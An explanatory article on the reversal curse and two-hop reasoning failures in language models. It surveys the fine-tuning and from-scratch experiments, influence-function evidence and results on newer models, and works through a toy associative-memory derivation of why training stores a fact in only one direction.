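# The reversal curse and two-hop reasoning failures: what they show about how language models store knowledge and what they believe

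## How a language model learns a fact, and two ways its knowledge falls short

A language model is the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A model trained only on text in which A comes before B may fail to give A when asked about B. This failure is called the reversal curse, after the paper *The Reversal Curse* (2023) by Berglund, Tong and colleagues. A related problem, two-hop reasoning failure, occurs with questions that require joining two facts. A model that answers correctly about each fact on its own often gets the joint question wrong unless it first writes out the step between them.

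Researchers have studied both failures closely, partly because they look too elementary for programs that can otherwise discuss almost anything. The failures also bear on an older question in philosophy, whether believing certain things means also believing what follows from them. Discussing the failures or the philosophical question requires a rough picture of how a language model learns a fact.

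### Predicting the next token

A language model takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for each token, a word or piece of a word, that might come next. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), the text is "so long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, and "your" and "that" smaller probabilities. To produce a longer text, the program picks a token, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the result. Question answering works the same way. After "Who wrote The Origin of Species?" a good model gives "Charles" a high probability, and once "Charles" has been added, it gives "Darwin" a high one.

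The model is a neural network, made of many small computing units that multiply their inputs by adjustable numbers called weights. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion adjustable numbers, nearly all of them weights. The weights stay the same from one question to the next, but the values the units compute from the text, called activations, change with every input.

A forward pass is one run of the network, from input to next token. The program splits the text into tokens and converts each token into a list of numbers. The network's layers process these lists and produce probabilities for the next token. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) stress in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* that the layers work in a fixed order. A late layer can therefore use what an early layer computed, but an early layer cannot use a late layer's results in the same pass. Generating a ten-token answer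 takes ten passes.

A language model learns facts during pretraining. The training program feeds it billions of tokens of text, much of it from the web, and has it predict each token from those before it. After each prediction, the program adjusts the model's weights slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. If the text contains the sentence "The author of A Room of One's Own is Virginia Woolf", training makes "Virginia" more probable after the words that precede it, and the model learns who wrote the book as a by-product.

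Developers then continue training the model on smaller, selected collections of text, for instance to make it follow instructions. This further training is called fine-tuning. It changes the same weights and, in its simplest form, uses the same method of prediction and correction.

Researchers who study the two failures mostly use fine-tuning to teach a model facts it cannot have seen before. Berglund and colleagues invented celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, director of "A Journey Through Time". Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, made up the nouns as well, with training sentences such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". Outsiders do not know exactly what text a commercial model was trained on, so a correct answer about a real celebrity might come from a web page that states it. When the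 celebrity is invented, the experimenters know what the model has read about that person because they wrote every sentence themselves.

A model may store a fact differently when it learns it from brief fine-tuning than when it learns it from many documents and wordings in pretraining. Balesni and colleagues raise this concern about their own experiments and tried to reduce it by writing thirty paraphrases of each item, so that the model would learn the fact and not just one sentence that expresses it.

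### A fact in the weights and a fact in the prompt

A much quicker way to give a model a fact is to type it into the prompt, the text that a user submits. Prompting changes the context, meaning the text that the model is working from, and with it the activations, but as Jurafsky and Martin explain, it does not change the weights. The model therefore loses whatever it took from the prompt when the conversation ends.

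Researchers have several names for this contrast. *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs in weights* (2022) distinguishes "in-weights" from "in-context" learning, and *Massive Values in Self-Attention Modules are the Key to Contextual Knowledge Understanding* (2025) separates "parametric" from "contextual" knowledge. Here, knowledge in the weights means what a model can answer from training alone, and knowledge in context means what it can answer because the prompt states it. If a user types "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" and then asks for the name of Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, the question tests knowledge in context. The same question with nothing before it tests knowledge in the weights, which is where the reversal curse appears.

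Lampinen and colleagues gave a model the same documents in two ways, fine-tuning it on them in one condition and putting them in the prompt in the other, and used the same test questions for both. This design separates what a model can do with information in its prompt from what it can do with the same information in its weights.

The contrast is also a reason to be careful with everyday words. Berglund and colleagues announced their findings on the web forum LessWrong in a post titled *LLMs trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A"*, and one commenter objected to the common remark that a model has "read its corpus". People who read a book remember some of it, whereas training computes predictions on a text and changes the weights in response, which may or may not leave anything worth calling a memory of the text.

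### Tom Cruise's mother and Russ's spouse

In the best-known example of a reversal failure, from 2023, Berglund and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4 who the actor Tom Cruise's mother was, and it correctly answered Mary Lee Pfeiffer. When they asked who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son was, it replied that it did not have that information. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, a 2026 survey, still uses this example. Berglund and colleagues suspect that GPT-4's training text contained many sentences that name Cruise before his mother and few that name her first, but they could not inspect that text, and they treat the example as only suggestive.

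Current chatbots may well answer the question correctly. A plausible explanation, which Zero To Mastery's *Exercise*, a page from an online course, gives but doesn't test, is that the example became famous and people discussing it posted many sentences about Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son online.

Reversing a fact means swapping the names and inverting the relation, so "Mary Lee Pfeiffer is the mother of Tom Cruise" becomes "Tom Cruise is the child of Mary Lee Pfeiffer". *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) states this formally. If training presents a fact A R B, where R is a relation, the fair reverse question asks for B R⁻¹ A, where R⁻¹ is the inverse relation. The slogan "A is B, so B is A" leaves out the change of relation. As a commenter under the LessWrong post pointed out, "the apple is red" doesn't imply that red is the apple. The forward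 direction is the order in which the model learned a fact, and the reverse direction is the opposite order, with the relation inverted.

The two-hop failure concerns questions that require combining two facts. Balesni and colleagues made up a set of married couples, including Russ and Hay, and gave Hay a birthplace, a city called Showing. (They picked the odd names because each is a single token.) "Who is Russ married to?" and "In which city was Hay born?" are one-hop questions, because each needs only one fact. "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" is a two-hop question, because it needs both. In the vocabulary of *Hopping Too Late* (2024), Russ is the source entity, Hay, whom the two-hop question never names, is the bridge entity, and Showing is the target entity.

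A model can answer such a question by writing "The person Russ is married to, Hay, was born in Showing". Intermediate steps written before the answer are called a chain of thought. Early users had to include worked examples in the prompt to get these steps, but developers now train models to produce them by default. Each token the model writes becomes part of the input to the next forward pass, so once it has written "Hay", it only has to answer a one-hop question about Hay. Balesni and colleagues tested whether a model can combine the facts without writing such steps, an ability called latent composition, by telling it to answer directly with no other text.

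Even under those conditions, a right answer may not show that the model combined two facts. The answer to "Who is the spouse of the performer of Imagine?" is John Lennon's spouse, Yoko Ono, but many pages mention the song and Ono together, so a model could link them without going through Lennon. Researchers call this a shortcut, and one way to prevent it is to use invented couples.

### Measuring what a model can answer

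One measure that recurs in this research is accuracy, the share of questions that the model gets right. Berglund and colleagues set the model's temperature, which controls how random its choice of each token is, to zero, so that it always produces its most probable token. They score answers by exact match, counting an answer as correct only if it matches the expected words. This suits names better than descriptions, because a description can be worded correctly in many ways. A refusal also counts as a failure, and Berglund and colleagues note that OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 to withhold information about private individuals.

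The other measure is likelihood, the probability the model gives to the right answer, whether or not it would produce that answer. For a description d and the matching name n, this is P(n | d), the probability of the name given a prompt containing the description. If the name has several tokens, its probability is the product of each token's probability given the prompt and the tokens before it. For example, if a model gives "Charles" a probability of 0.5, and "Darwin" 0.9 after "Charles", it gives "Charles Darwin" 0.45. Because many of these probabilities are tiny, researchers usually report their logarithms. With natural logarithms, a log-probability of −10 is about one chance in 22,000, and an increase of one multiplies the probability by about 2.7.

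The probability of the right name shows little on its own, because fine-tuning on thirty invented celebrities may make all thirty names more probable, whatever the question. Berglund and colleagues therefore compare P(n | d) with P(nᵣ | d), where nᵣ is a random wrong name from the same training set. For each celebrity, they average the log-probabilities over ten wordings of the question that the model did not see in training. They then run statistical tests for a difference between the right names and the random ones. If there is none, the description has not made the right name more likely than a wrong one.

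Balesni and colleagues make the same comparison for two-hop questions, using the loss (the negative log-probability, so lower is better). They compare the loss on the true birthplaces with the loss on birthplaces shuffled among the questions. Lampinen and colleagues use likelihood to run a multiple-choice test without showing the model the choices. They score the right answer and several wrong ones, and check which scores highest. Guessing would be right one time in four with one right name and three wrong ones, and one time in thirty when the model picks from thirty names.

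Likelihood is a more sensitive measure than exact match. A model might give the right name a probability of 0.05 and a random name 0.001, which is a clear trace of the fact, and still score zero on exact match because it gives some other name a higher probability. But both measures look only at output. Berglund and colleagues point out that training teaches a model to predict what people would write, so a model could in principle have inferred the reversed fact and still not "tell us" when asked.

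### What the model has

A person who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space can also answer the question "Who was the first woman to travel to space?" Someone who knows that Russ married Hay, and that Hay comes from Showing, seems to know at once where Russ's spouse comes from.

Human recall also depends on direction. People recite the alphabet more slowly backwards than forwards, and psychologists have found the same for other sequences. A commenter under the LessWrong post predicted that people, too, would do worse when asked about Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son than about Tom Cruise's mother, because they remember the relationship as a fact about Cruise. A fair test would ask a separate group each question, since anyone who has just answered one has the fact fresh in mind, much like a model with the fact in its prompt. Berglund and colleagues accept that the effects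 look alike, but they know of no human case in which the reverse direction fails as completely as it does in their experiments.

Ignorance of the rule cannot explain the model's failure either. According to "The Reversal Curse", GPT-4 easily infers "B is A" when "A is B" is in its prompt. So a model can answer a question about a fact, which is the ordinary test for knowing it, and can show that it is able to make the inference, yet still fail to produce the consequence. It is not obvious how to describe what such a model has learned, partly because it is easy to conflate three questions that need different kinds of evidence.

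The network might store the fact as a single association between two people, which it can retrieve from either name, or as an entry that leads from Tom Cruise to Mary Lee Pfeiffer, with no entry leading back. One commenter on LessWrong had expected the single association, while Neel Nanda, who studies the internal workings of neural networks, argued for one-way entries. Deciding between them requires evidence about weights, activations and the training process.

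A fact could be present in a network and still be out of reach of a particular question. Similarly, a printed telephone directory contains the answer to "Whose number is this?", but a reader who has only the number must go through the whole book to find it. How much the model can retrieve may depend on the wording of the question, what else is in the prompt, and whether the model is allowed to write a chain of thought first.

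A model's answers can conflict, which can make it unclear what the model believes. The physicist Ed Witten won a Fields Medal, a prize in mathematics, in 1990. When a LessWrong commenter asked ChatGPT what work had earned him the 1990 medal, it replied that he had never won one. When asked who won the medal in 1990, it included Witten in the list. This is a single anecdote about an old system, but more tests of the same kind would not settle whether ChatGPT believed that Witten had won, because that also depends on what a belief is. A belief could be a record somewhere in the system, or a readiness to answer and act in certain ways. If it is a readiness, there is a further question of how many of those ways are needed.

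## What the reversal experiments found

### The exact claim

Berglund and colleagues summarize their result as a failure to get from "A is B" to "B is A", but they tested a narrower claim. Suppose a model trains on many sentences that state the same fact, always with A before B, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The claim is that when the model is then asked who directed the work, "Daphne Barrington" is no more probable than other invented names from the same training set. In symbols, P(n | d) is no higher than P(nᵣ | d), where d is the description, n is the right name and nᵣ is a random name from that set.

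The reversal curse is a claim about models that predict text from left to right, and about facts that appear in their training data in only one order. If other training sentences state a fact in the opposite order, the model can learn the reverse direction from them, so the claim does not predict a failure.

In September 2023 the linguistics blog Language Log posted the first abstract by Berglund and colleagues, and one commenter defended the models' behaviour as proper caution about the word "is". "Socrates is a man" doesn't imply that man is Socrates, because "is" there puts Socrates in a group. Only a sentence where "is" states identity can be reversed. Another commenter noted that the definite article usually marks this use, as in "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of Abyssal Melodies". The experiments with invented celebrities rely on this kind of sentence, and Berglund and colleagues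 meant each description to pick out one person.

Some real relations, such as "mother of", are not symmetric. The reverse question uses the inverse relation, "child of", which may have several right answers where the original has one. Tom Cruise has one mother, but she may have other children. A model that reversed every sentence would therefore reason no better than one that never did. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* uses the term "over-reversal" for reversals that the original fact does not support.

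The first version's abstract described the result as "a basic failure of logical deduction". A later version drops that phrase from the abstract, and its introduction calls the comparison with deduction a simplification. Berglund and colleagues rely more on a claim about learning from patterns. Writers vary the order of their sentences, so a name and description that appear in one order are more likely than a random pair to appear elsewhere in the reverse order. A model that had learned this pattern would assign a higher probability to "B is A" after training on "A is B", even if it could not do logic, and the likelihood test measures whether this happens.

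### Thirty facts, thirty wordings

For their main experiment, Berglund and colleagues had GPT-4 write pairs of names and descriptions of fictitious people, then randomly assigned the pairs to three groups of 30 facts. Every document in the first group put the name before the description, and every document in the second put the description first. The third group gave each fact in both orders, in separate documents. They included this group to show the model that facts in this collection tend to appear in both orders, and did not test the model on it. They used 30 paraphrases of each fact per order, which made 3,600 short documents in all.

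They fine-tuned four sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters (the model's adjustable numbers), on these documents and then asked about each fact in ten new wordings. When the description came first in training, the largest model gave the name 96.7% of the time. When the name came first, it gave the description 50.0% of the time. The second score is lower partly because exact match counts a correct description as wrong if its wording differs.

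In the reverse direction the same model scored 0.1% and 0.0%, lower than the 3% or so expected from picking at random from the list of thirty names. This may be because the model was also trained on a group of names that follow their descriptions. It may produce those names in response to any description, and all of them are wrong for the other group.

The likelihood test used the facts whose names had come first. Berglund and colleagues trained three models at each of the four sizes. For each of the twelve models, they compared the log-probabilities of the 30 right names with those of 30 random ones, testing for a difference in the averages and for any difference in the distributions. Each test gives a p-value, the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if there were really none, and researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as significant. The smallest p-value in any run was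 0.07, and in that run the right names were less likely than the random ones, with an average log-probability of −10.20 against −9.26. The right names were slightly less likely on average in eleven of the twelve runs. Samples of thirty are small enough that the tests could miss a small increase in the right names' likelihood, but the averages show no sign of one.

Berglund and colleagues then tried several ways to remove the effect, and none worked. They enlarged the collection to 40,000 documents, with 100 facts per group and 100 paraphrases of each, and the smallest GPT-3 scored 99.9% on description-first facts in the trained order and 0.0% in reverse. They also varied the training settings, repeated the experiment on Llama-1, a family of models from Meta, and tried prompt tuning, which leaves the weights unchanged and trains a short run of numbers placed in front of the input.

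In the control experiment, each prompt contained three worked examples, then a statement such as "<name> is <description>", then the reverse question. All four sizes of GPT-3 answered every question correctly, except that the smallest scored 96.67% on one of the two groups. So a model with 350 million parameters could reverse nearly every fact in its prompt, while one 500 times as large could not reverse the facts it had learned in training.

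### Celebrities' parents

Berglund and colleagues also tested whether the effect extends from invented people to real ones. They asked GPT-4 to name the parents of the 1,000 most popular celebrities on the film database IMDb. It succeeded 79% of the time, which gave them 1,573 pairs of celebrity and parent. When they gave GPT-4 the parent's name and asked for a child, it named the celebrity 33% of the time.

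These two figures come from different sets of pairs. The second round used only pairs that GPT-4 had got right in the first, so on those pairs its score in the first round's direction was 100% by construction. This selection also favours that direction, because nobody collected pairs that GPT-4 knew only from the parent's side. The scoring was generous, though, since Berglund and colleagues asked each question ten times, to allow for parents with several children, and counted a single correct answer as a success.

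"The Reversal Curse" gives other reasons to doubt its result. As with the question about Tom Cruise's mother, the researchers could not check the order of the names in GPT-4's training text. The score seemed to depend on the prompt, and a slightly different one might have raised it. GPT-4 may also have scored lower because it refused to discuss private individuals, and the celebrity's parent is usually the more private of the two. The prompt may have encouraged refusals, since one of its worked examples gives "I don't know" as the right answer.

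To address the worry that refusals explained the gap, Berglund and colleagues repeated the test on Llama-1 models that had only been pretrained, without the later training that teaches a model to decline questions. They measured the probability that these models gave to the right answer, and every model was much better at naming the parent than the child. Refusal is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap. The experiment doesn't show that word order in the training text caused the gap, and they call their conclusions from it tentative.

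### Reversed instructions

The third experiment used instructions instead of facts about people. Berglund and colleagues wrote 1,100 question-answer pairs, such as "What was your favorite book as a child?" and "Charlotte's Web", and turned each into an instruction. One version of the training set used the form "Answer <question> with <answer>", and the other used "Answer with <answer> when you see <question>". For 1,000 of the pairs, they also included the question followed by its answer, so that the model had examples of the instructions being followed. They tested the model on the remaining 100.

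Llama-1 models of three sizes got more than 80% of these questions right when the instruction had put the question first, and less than 7% when it had put the answer first. A model picking at random from its training answers would score below 7%, but it could reach that level by choosing an answer that fit the question's subject. The answer-first score fluctuated between 0% and 7% throughout training.

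In this experiment, the model had to give an ordinary answer to an ordinary question, and it had been trained on a thousand examples of the pattern it needed to follow. The result therefore rules out one simple explanation of the celebrity experiments, that models have difficulty producing unfamiliar names.

### The prompt and the completion

One early objection concerned how Berglund and colleagues formatted the sentences they used to fine-tune GPT-3. A fine-tuning service can take each document in two parts, a prompt and a completion. If training corrects the model only on the completion, and the name is always in the prompt, the model gets no practice producing the name, so its later failure to do so would be unsurprising. Andrew Mayne made a version of this argument in a post called "Is the Reversal Curse Real?" In the accompanying notes, *This is the training data for my blog post*,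 he reports better results from leaving the prompt empty and putting the whole text in the completion.

Berglund and colleagues' appendix gives a partial answer. Their GPT-3 settings trained the model to predict the prompt as well as the completion. Mayne's test is also hard to compare with theirs because he taught a model about an invented book by Tom Cruise, whose name was already probable because the model had seen it so often. To show a reversal, the model would have to name Cruise more often for this book than for other invented books. The likelihood test makes this kind of comparison with random names.

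A broader objection is that 30 facts and a few thousand documents are a poor imitation of pretraining. Berglund and colleagues say they tested fine-tuning because of cost. They also point out that no experiment can prove a negative like theirs, since an untested set-up might succeed. The case for the reversal curse therefore depends on whether other methods produce the same result, and two other groups found that they did in the same year.

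### Models trained from scratch

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained their own models from scratch instead of using fine-tuned commercial ones. The training text was a set of biographies of 100,000 made-up people, giving each person's birth date, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and place of work. Every biography opened with the person's name, as in "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996". In some versions of the data, each person had five differently worded biographies with the sentences in random order. Models trained on these versions answered more than 96% of the forward questions, such as where Anya was born.

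Allen-Zhu and Li then taught the models to answer reverse questions, such as who was born on a certain date in a certain city. They trained the models on questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half, whose biographies the models had also read. Even in the easiest of the ten tasks, where the question listed all six facts about a person and asked only for the first name, accuracy was near zero. It stayed near zero when they put the full name at the start of every sentence, and when they used fifty times as many people and larger models.

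Only changing the order of the text helped. Allen-Zhu and Li moved the first mention of the name to the second sentence, the third, or the very end, and accuracy rose when some of the facts came before the name. They add that this no longer counts as reversal, since the text now gives the facts and the name in the order the question requires.

They draw a blunter conclusion than Berglund and colleagues, that language models of this type "cannot perform inverse knowledge search, period" and are therefore unfit to serve as databases. Their evidence supports this well for facts that the training text gives in only one order. The complaints about small data sets and about the split between prompt and completion do not apply, since the models learned from whole biographies. However, the biographies are synthetic and far more uniform than web text.

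### Tracing an answer to its training text

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) came upon the effect in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, while investigating which pretraining texts most influenced the answers of models with up to 52 billion parameters. An influence function estimates how much adding a particular text to a model's training data would change the model's probability for a particular output. For the sentence "The first President of the United States was George Washington", the most influential texts consistently mentioned the first president before naming Washington.

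To find out why, they wrote training sentences about the fictional Republic of Astrobia, whose first president was Zorald Pfaff. They then estimated how much each sentence influenced the model's tendency to complete "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was" with his name. Rewording the sentence made little difference as long as the meaning stayed the same and the name came last. Putting the name first reduced the influence sharply, though not to zero.

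The researchers traced the remaining influence to the name itself. When they deleted the phrase about the presidency from a reversed sentence, its influence stayed the same. Training on any text that contains "Zorald Pfaff" makes those words somewhat more probable later, and the reversed sentence had no further effect. A second invented fact, about the composition of a substance called gleem, showed the same pattern.

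The effect also appeared in translation. For a prompt that asked for a passage in Mandarin, the influential texts were mostly English passages followed by their Mandarin translations. The researchers report that putting the Mandarin first reduced the influence by at least a factor of ten. In their printed example it fell less, from 0.116 to 0.030, but that is close to the 0.020 for a text containing only the Mandarin.

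This evidence comes from a very different method and concerns pretraining, so it fills the main gap in Berglund and colleagues' experiments. Its weakness is that nobody retrained a model. Influence functions estimate the effect of small changes around the finished weights, and Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that over a full training run a model might learn to generalise across word orders in a way their method cannot detect.

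### Newer models

All of these experiments used models from 2023 or earlier. Researchers have since repeated the fine-tuning test on newer ones. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* reports results for three that write from left to right, Llama-3.1 8B, Qwen-2.5 7B and Qwen-3.5 4B, the last of which the paper describes as reasoning-oriented. For comparison it includes LLaDA, a masked diffusion model, which learns by filling in blanks anywhere in a text. The researchers fine-tuned each model on facts in one order and then asked in both. These are the scores on T-REx, a collection of facts that each link an entity to a description through a relation:

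| Model | Trained order | Reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 87.3% | 2.8% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 89.8% | 2.3% |
| Qwen-3.5 4B | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| LLaDA 8B (masked diffusion) | 92.3% | 81.5% |

On two other sets of facts, about parents and children and about people and their descriptions, the three left-to-right models mostly scored below 7% in reverse. The exception was Llama-3.1, which reached 15.9% when it was trained on sentences that name the parent first and then asked for the parent. The parent-child facts come from Berglund and colleagues' celebrity data, so Llama-3.1 may already have learned some of them from pretraining text, which often names the parent second.

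The newer models thus fail at reversal about as badly as GPT-3 did. But all three are small, and the test limited answers to 32 tokens, which leaves a reasoning-oriented model little room to reason in writing before it answers. The table also doesn't show how often a large commercial model will fail on an ordinary question, because that depends on how its training text stated the fact.

### Facts that appear in both orders

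In *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026), researchers trained models on controlled sets of related facts. When the training text gave facts in both orders, accuracy in the forward and reverse directions became nearly identical. The researchers argue that the models understand inverse relations well enough, and that reversal failures come from the order of the training text.

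If so, web text will often hide the effect. Berglund and colleagues expect useful information to occur many times in a large pretraining set, in different orders, so a model asked about a well-known fact has probably read it both ways and can answer correctly without reversing anything. But most people and things are rarely mentioned, and some facts about them will appear in only one order. A user is therefore more likely to see the reversal curse when asking about an obscure person than about a famous one.

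GPT-4 struggles to recall the preceding sentence even in a famous text. *Pride and Prejudice* must be among the most copied novels on the web, but the copies keep its sentences in the same order. When Allen-Zhu and Li gave GPT-4 sentences from the novel, the model produced the next sentence 65.9% of the time and the preceding one 0.8% of the time. People also find it hard to recall the preceding line, so Allen-Zhu and Li added tasks with Chinese idioms and poems that they believed many high-school graduates in China would find simple. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 struggled with those too.

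The Bible was an exception. GPT-4 could find the verse before a given one if it wrote out its steps, first giving the verse's number, then subtracting one, then quoting the verse with that number. Allen-Zhu and Li explain that verse numbers on the web appear sometimes before the verse and sometimes after it, so the model has learned to recall either one from the other.

To run a test on real facts, researchers would need to know which ones appeared in a model's training data in only one order. Other researchers have already located the mentions of each entity in the pretraining text of two openly documented models, GPT-J and Bloom. Berglund and colleagues suggest searching those records for facts that appear in only one direction.

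## Why training stores a fact in one direction

The experiments link the failure to the order of the names in the training text. Working through a small memory by hand shows why order could matter so much.

### A memory with one fact in it

A neural network represents a name as a vector, which is a list of numbers. A language model has two vectors for each name. It uses the input vector when it reads the name, and the output vector when it works out how probable the name is as the next word. Call Tom Cruise A and his mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, B, and give them these vectors:

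| | Input vector | Output vector |
|---|---|---|
| A (Tom Cruise) | aᵢₙ = (1, 0) | aₒᵤₜ = (0.6, 0.8) |
| B (Mary Lee Pfeiffer) | bᵢₙ = (0, 1) | bₒᵤₜ = (0.8, −0.6) |

The memory is a matrix W, a grid of weights that turns an input vector into an output vector. Storing "A's mother is B" means setting W = bₒᵤₜ aᵢₙᵀ. Each weight is the product of one number from B's output vector and one from A's input vector, so the top row is (0.8, 0) and the bottom row is (−0.6, 0).

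To look up a name, we use its input vector as the cue, multiply each number in a row of W by the matching number in the cue, and add the products. With A as the cue, the top row gives 0.8 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 0.8 and the bottom row gives −0.6. The result, (0.8, −0.6), is B's output vector, which is the correct answer. With B as the cue, both rows give 0, and the result, (0, 0), favours no name over any other.

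For any cue x, W x = bₒᵤₜ (aᵢₙ · x). The dot product aᵢₙ · x here measures how closely the cue resembles A, so the memory returns B's output vector scaled by that resemblance and can never return anything else. In a real network, the input vectors of two names overlap a little. If the overlap between A and B were 0.05, cueing with B would return a twentieth of B's output vector, which doesn't favour A. Using one vector per name for both reading and predicting doesn't help. W is then b aᵀ, and cueing it with b gives zero when a and b are at right angles.

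The reverse direction needs its own entry, aₒᵤₜ bᵢₙᵀ, whose rows are (0, 0.6) and (0, 0.8). Adding it to W gives a matrix with rows (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8), which returns B when given A and A when given B.

The original W contains enough information to get from B to A. Multiplying it from the other side, bₒᵤₜᵀ W, gives (1, 0), which is A's input vector. A researcher with access to the weights could do this calculation, but the network cannot, because it multiplies in only one direction. When given B, it also starts from B's input vector instead of the output vector the calculation requires.

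### What one step of training changes

Somebody filled in the toy memory so that it stores each fact in one direction. Training a model to reduce the next-token loss produces the same one-way storage by itself.

After the cue A, let the score of each possible next name k be sₖ = kₒᵤₜ · W aᵢₙ. The model turns scores into probabilities by taking pₖ = exp(sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ), and the loss when the next name is B is −log p_B. Differentiating the loss with respect to W gives the change that a training step makes:

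ΔW = η (bₒᵤₜ − Σₖ pₖ kₒᵤₜ) aᵢₙᵀ

Here η is the step size. The bracket contains B's output vector minus the average of all the output vectors, weighted by the probability the model currently gives each name. The vector to its right, aᵢₙ, is the input vector of A, the name the model has just read. Every training step on this sentence adds some vector times aᵢₙᵀ, so no number of steps changes the result for a cue whose input vector is at right angles to aᵢₙ.

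Suppose there are four names, with unit-length vectors at right angles to one another, and W starts at zero. Each name then has a probability of 25% after any cue. One step with η = 1 raises B's score after A to 0.75 and lowers the other three scores to −0.25, which raises B's probability to about 48%. After the cue B, every score is still zero, so A's probability is still 25%.

Real networks have many matrices, but the change in each is also an error vector multiplied by the matrix's input. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) uses this to rewrite any linear layer trained by gradient descent as a lookup system over its training examples. When a model learns to predict B in "A's mother is B", the inputs at every layer come only from "A's mother is", because the model has not read B yet. The sentence therefore doesn't train the network to produce A after reading B.

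The next-token loss does not itself favour one order. *Reversal Invariance* (Sahasrabudhe, 2025) proves that the loss is the same for a body of text and for that text written backwards, once the tokens and positions are relabelled to match. If the sentence were the other way round, training would write the entry aₒᵤₜ bᵢₙᵀ and leave out the other. The proof compares whole collections of text and the paper reports no experiments, but the result supports the view that the direction of a stored fact comes from the order in which people wrote it.

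The toy memory is much simpler than a real language model. It doesn't represent relations, so it cannot distinguish Cruise's mother from his employer. It treats each name as a single unit, while most real names are several tokens. It has one layer, no attention (the mechanism by which a model combines information from different positions in the text), and no way to learn a rule. The last omission matters most because a real model is trained on many facts in both orders, and might learn from them to store both orders whenever it stores one.

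*Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) analyzes the reversal curse mathematically. Its simplest model scores the next token y after x as xᵀΘy, where x and y are the tokens' vectors and Θ is a matrix of weights. The training data contain many pairs in both orders, such as authors and their books, and one pair in a single order. The paper proves that if the vectors have enough dimensions, training can make the loss on the training data as small as one likes while the loss on the missing order stays near the level of a random guess. When each token has its own coordinate, training on token i followed by token j raises the weight Θᵢⱼ, but the reverse question depends on a different weight, Θⱼᵢ.

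Zhu and colleagues prove a similar result for a one-layer transformer, the type of network behind current language models, with three-token sentences. As training continues, the probability of the right answer approaches 1 in the trained order but never rises above 1/M in the other order, where M is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. They also trained a 24-layer transformer on 140 pairs in both orders and 60 pairs in one order. Over ten runs, the model did no better than a uniform guess on the missing orders. The scores linking the tokens of those pairs in the untrained direction were close to zero, while the other three groups of scores they plotted were large.

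The theorems cover only very small models, and 140 pairs may be too few for a large model to pick up a rule. Still, the theorems show that adding examples of reversal doesn't have to help, because in these models each new fact has its own weights and the examples train other weights.

### Lookup tables in real networks

A transformer's layers contain feed-forward blocks, which process the vector at each position separately. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) points out that such a block works almost like a lookup memory. The block compares its input x with a set of vectors called keys, kᵢ, and for each key that matches, it adds a corresponding vector called a value, vᵢ, to its output. The output is Σᵢ f(x · kᵢ) vᵢ, where f is a simple function that, in common versions, turns weak matches into zero. The paper conjectures that each key picks out a pattern in the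 text so far and its value represents the words likely to come next.

The toy memory has one key, aᵢₙ, and one value, bₒᵤₜ. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) describes a model in which a single matrix replaces the feed-forward block. The formula for that matrix extends the toy one to a sum over pairs of tokens. Each term is one token's output vector times another's input vector, weighted by the logarithm of how often the first token follows the second. In real feed-forward blocks, a single fact may involve many keys in several layers. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) presents the lookup reading as one interpretation of these blocks.

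Experiments that edit a model's weights support the interpretation. ROME (rank-one model editing) changes one fact by altering one matrix W in a middle layer. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) explains the underlying idea, which goes back to work on matrix memories by Anderson and Kohonen in 1972. ROME finds the key k that the model computes for a subject and a value v that would make the model give the new answer, then adds a small matrix Δ chosen so that (W + Δ) k ≈ v. As *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) notes, the added matrix is always a column vector times a row vector, the same form as bₒᵤₜ aᵢₙᵀ.

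These edits work in one direction. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), which introduced ROME, reports that GPT stores "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" separately from "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle", and changing both takes two edits. BAKE, a later test of editing methods described in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), also showed that an editor can change the forward answer without changing the reverse one.

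This editing method writes a one-directional entry, so the edit by itself doesn't show how training stored the original fact. The model's old answer to the reverse question, which survives the edit, is better evidence. If the model had stored the fact in one place and used it for both questions, overwriting that place should have affected both answers.

### Word order or the meaning of "son"

A model might also fail at reversal because it doesn't understand inverse relations. For example, it may not have learned that if John is Paul's father, Paul is John's son. Most tests cannot distinguish this from a problem with order, because the usual reverse question changes both the relation and the order of the names.

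*Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, the controlled study from January 2026, distinguishes between the two explanations with questions about invented families. Suppose the training text states only that "A is the father of B". The question "Who is the son of A?" requires the inverse relation but keeps the names in their trained order, since it gives A and asks for B. The question "Who is the father of B?" keeps the stated relation but reverses the names. A model that doesn't understand inverse relations should fail the question about the son, and a model that can recall the names only in their trained order should fail the question about the father.

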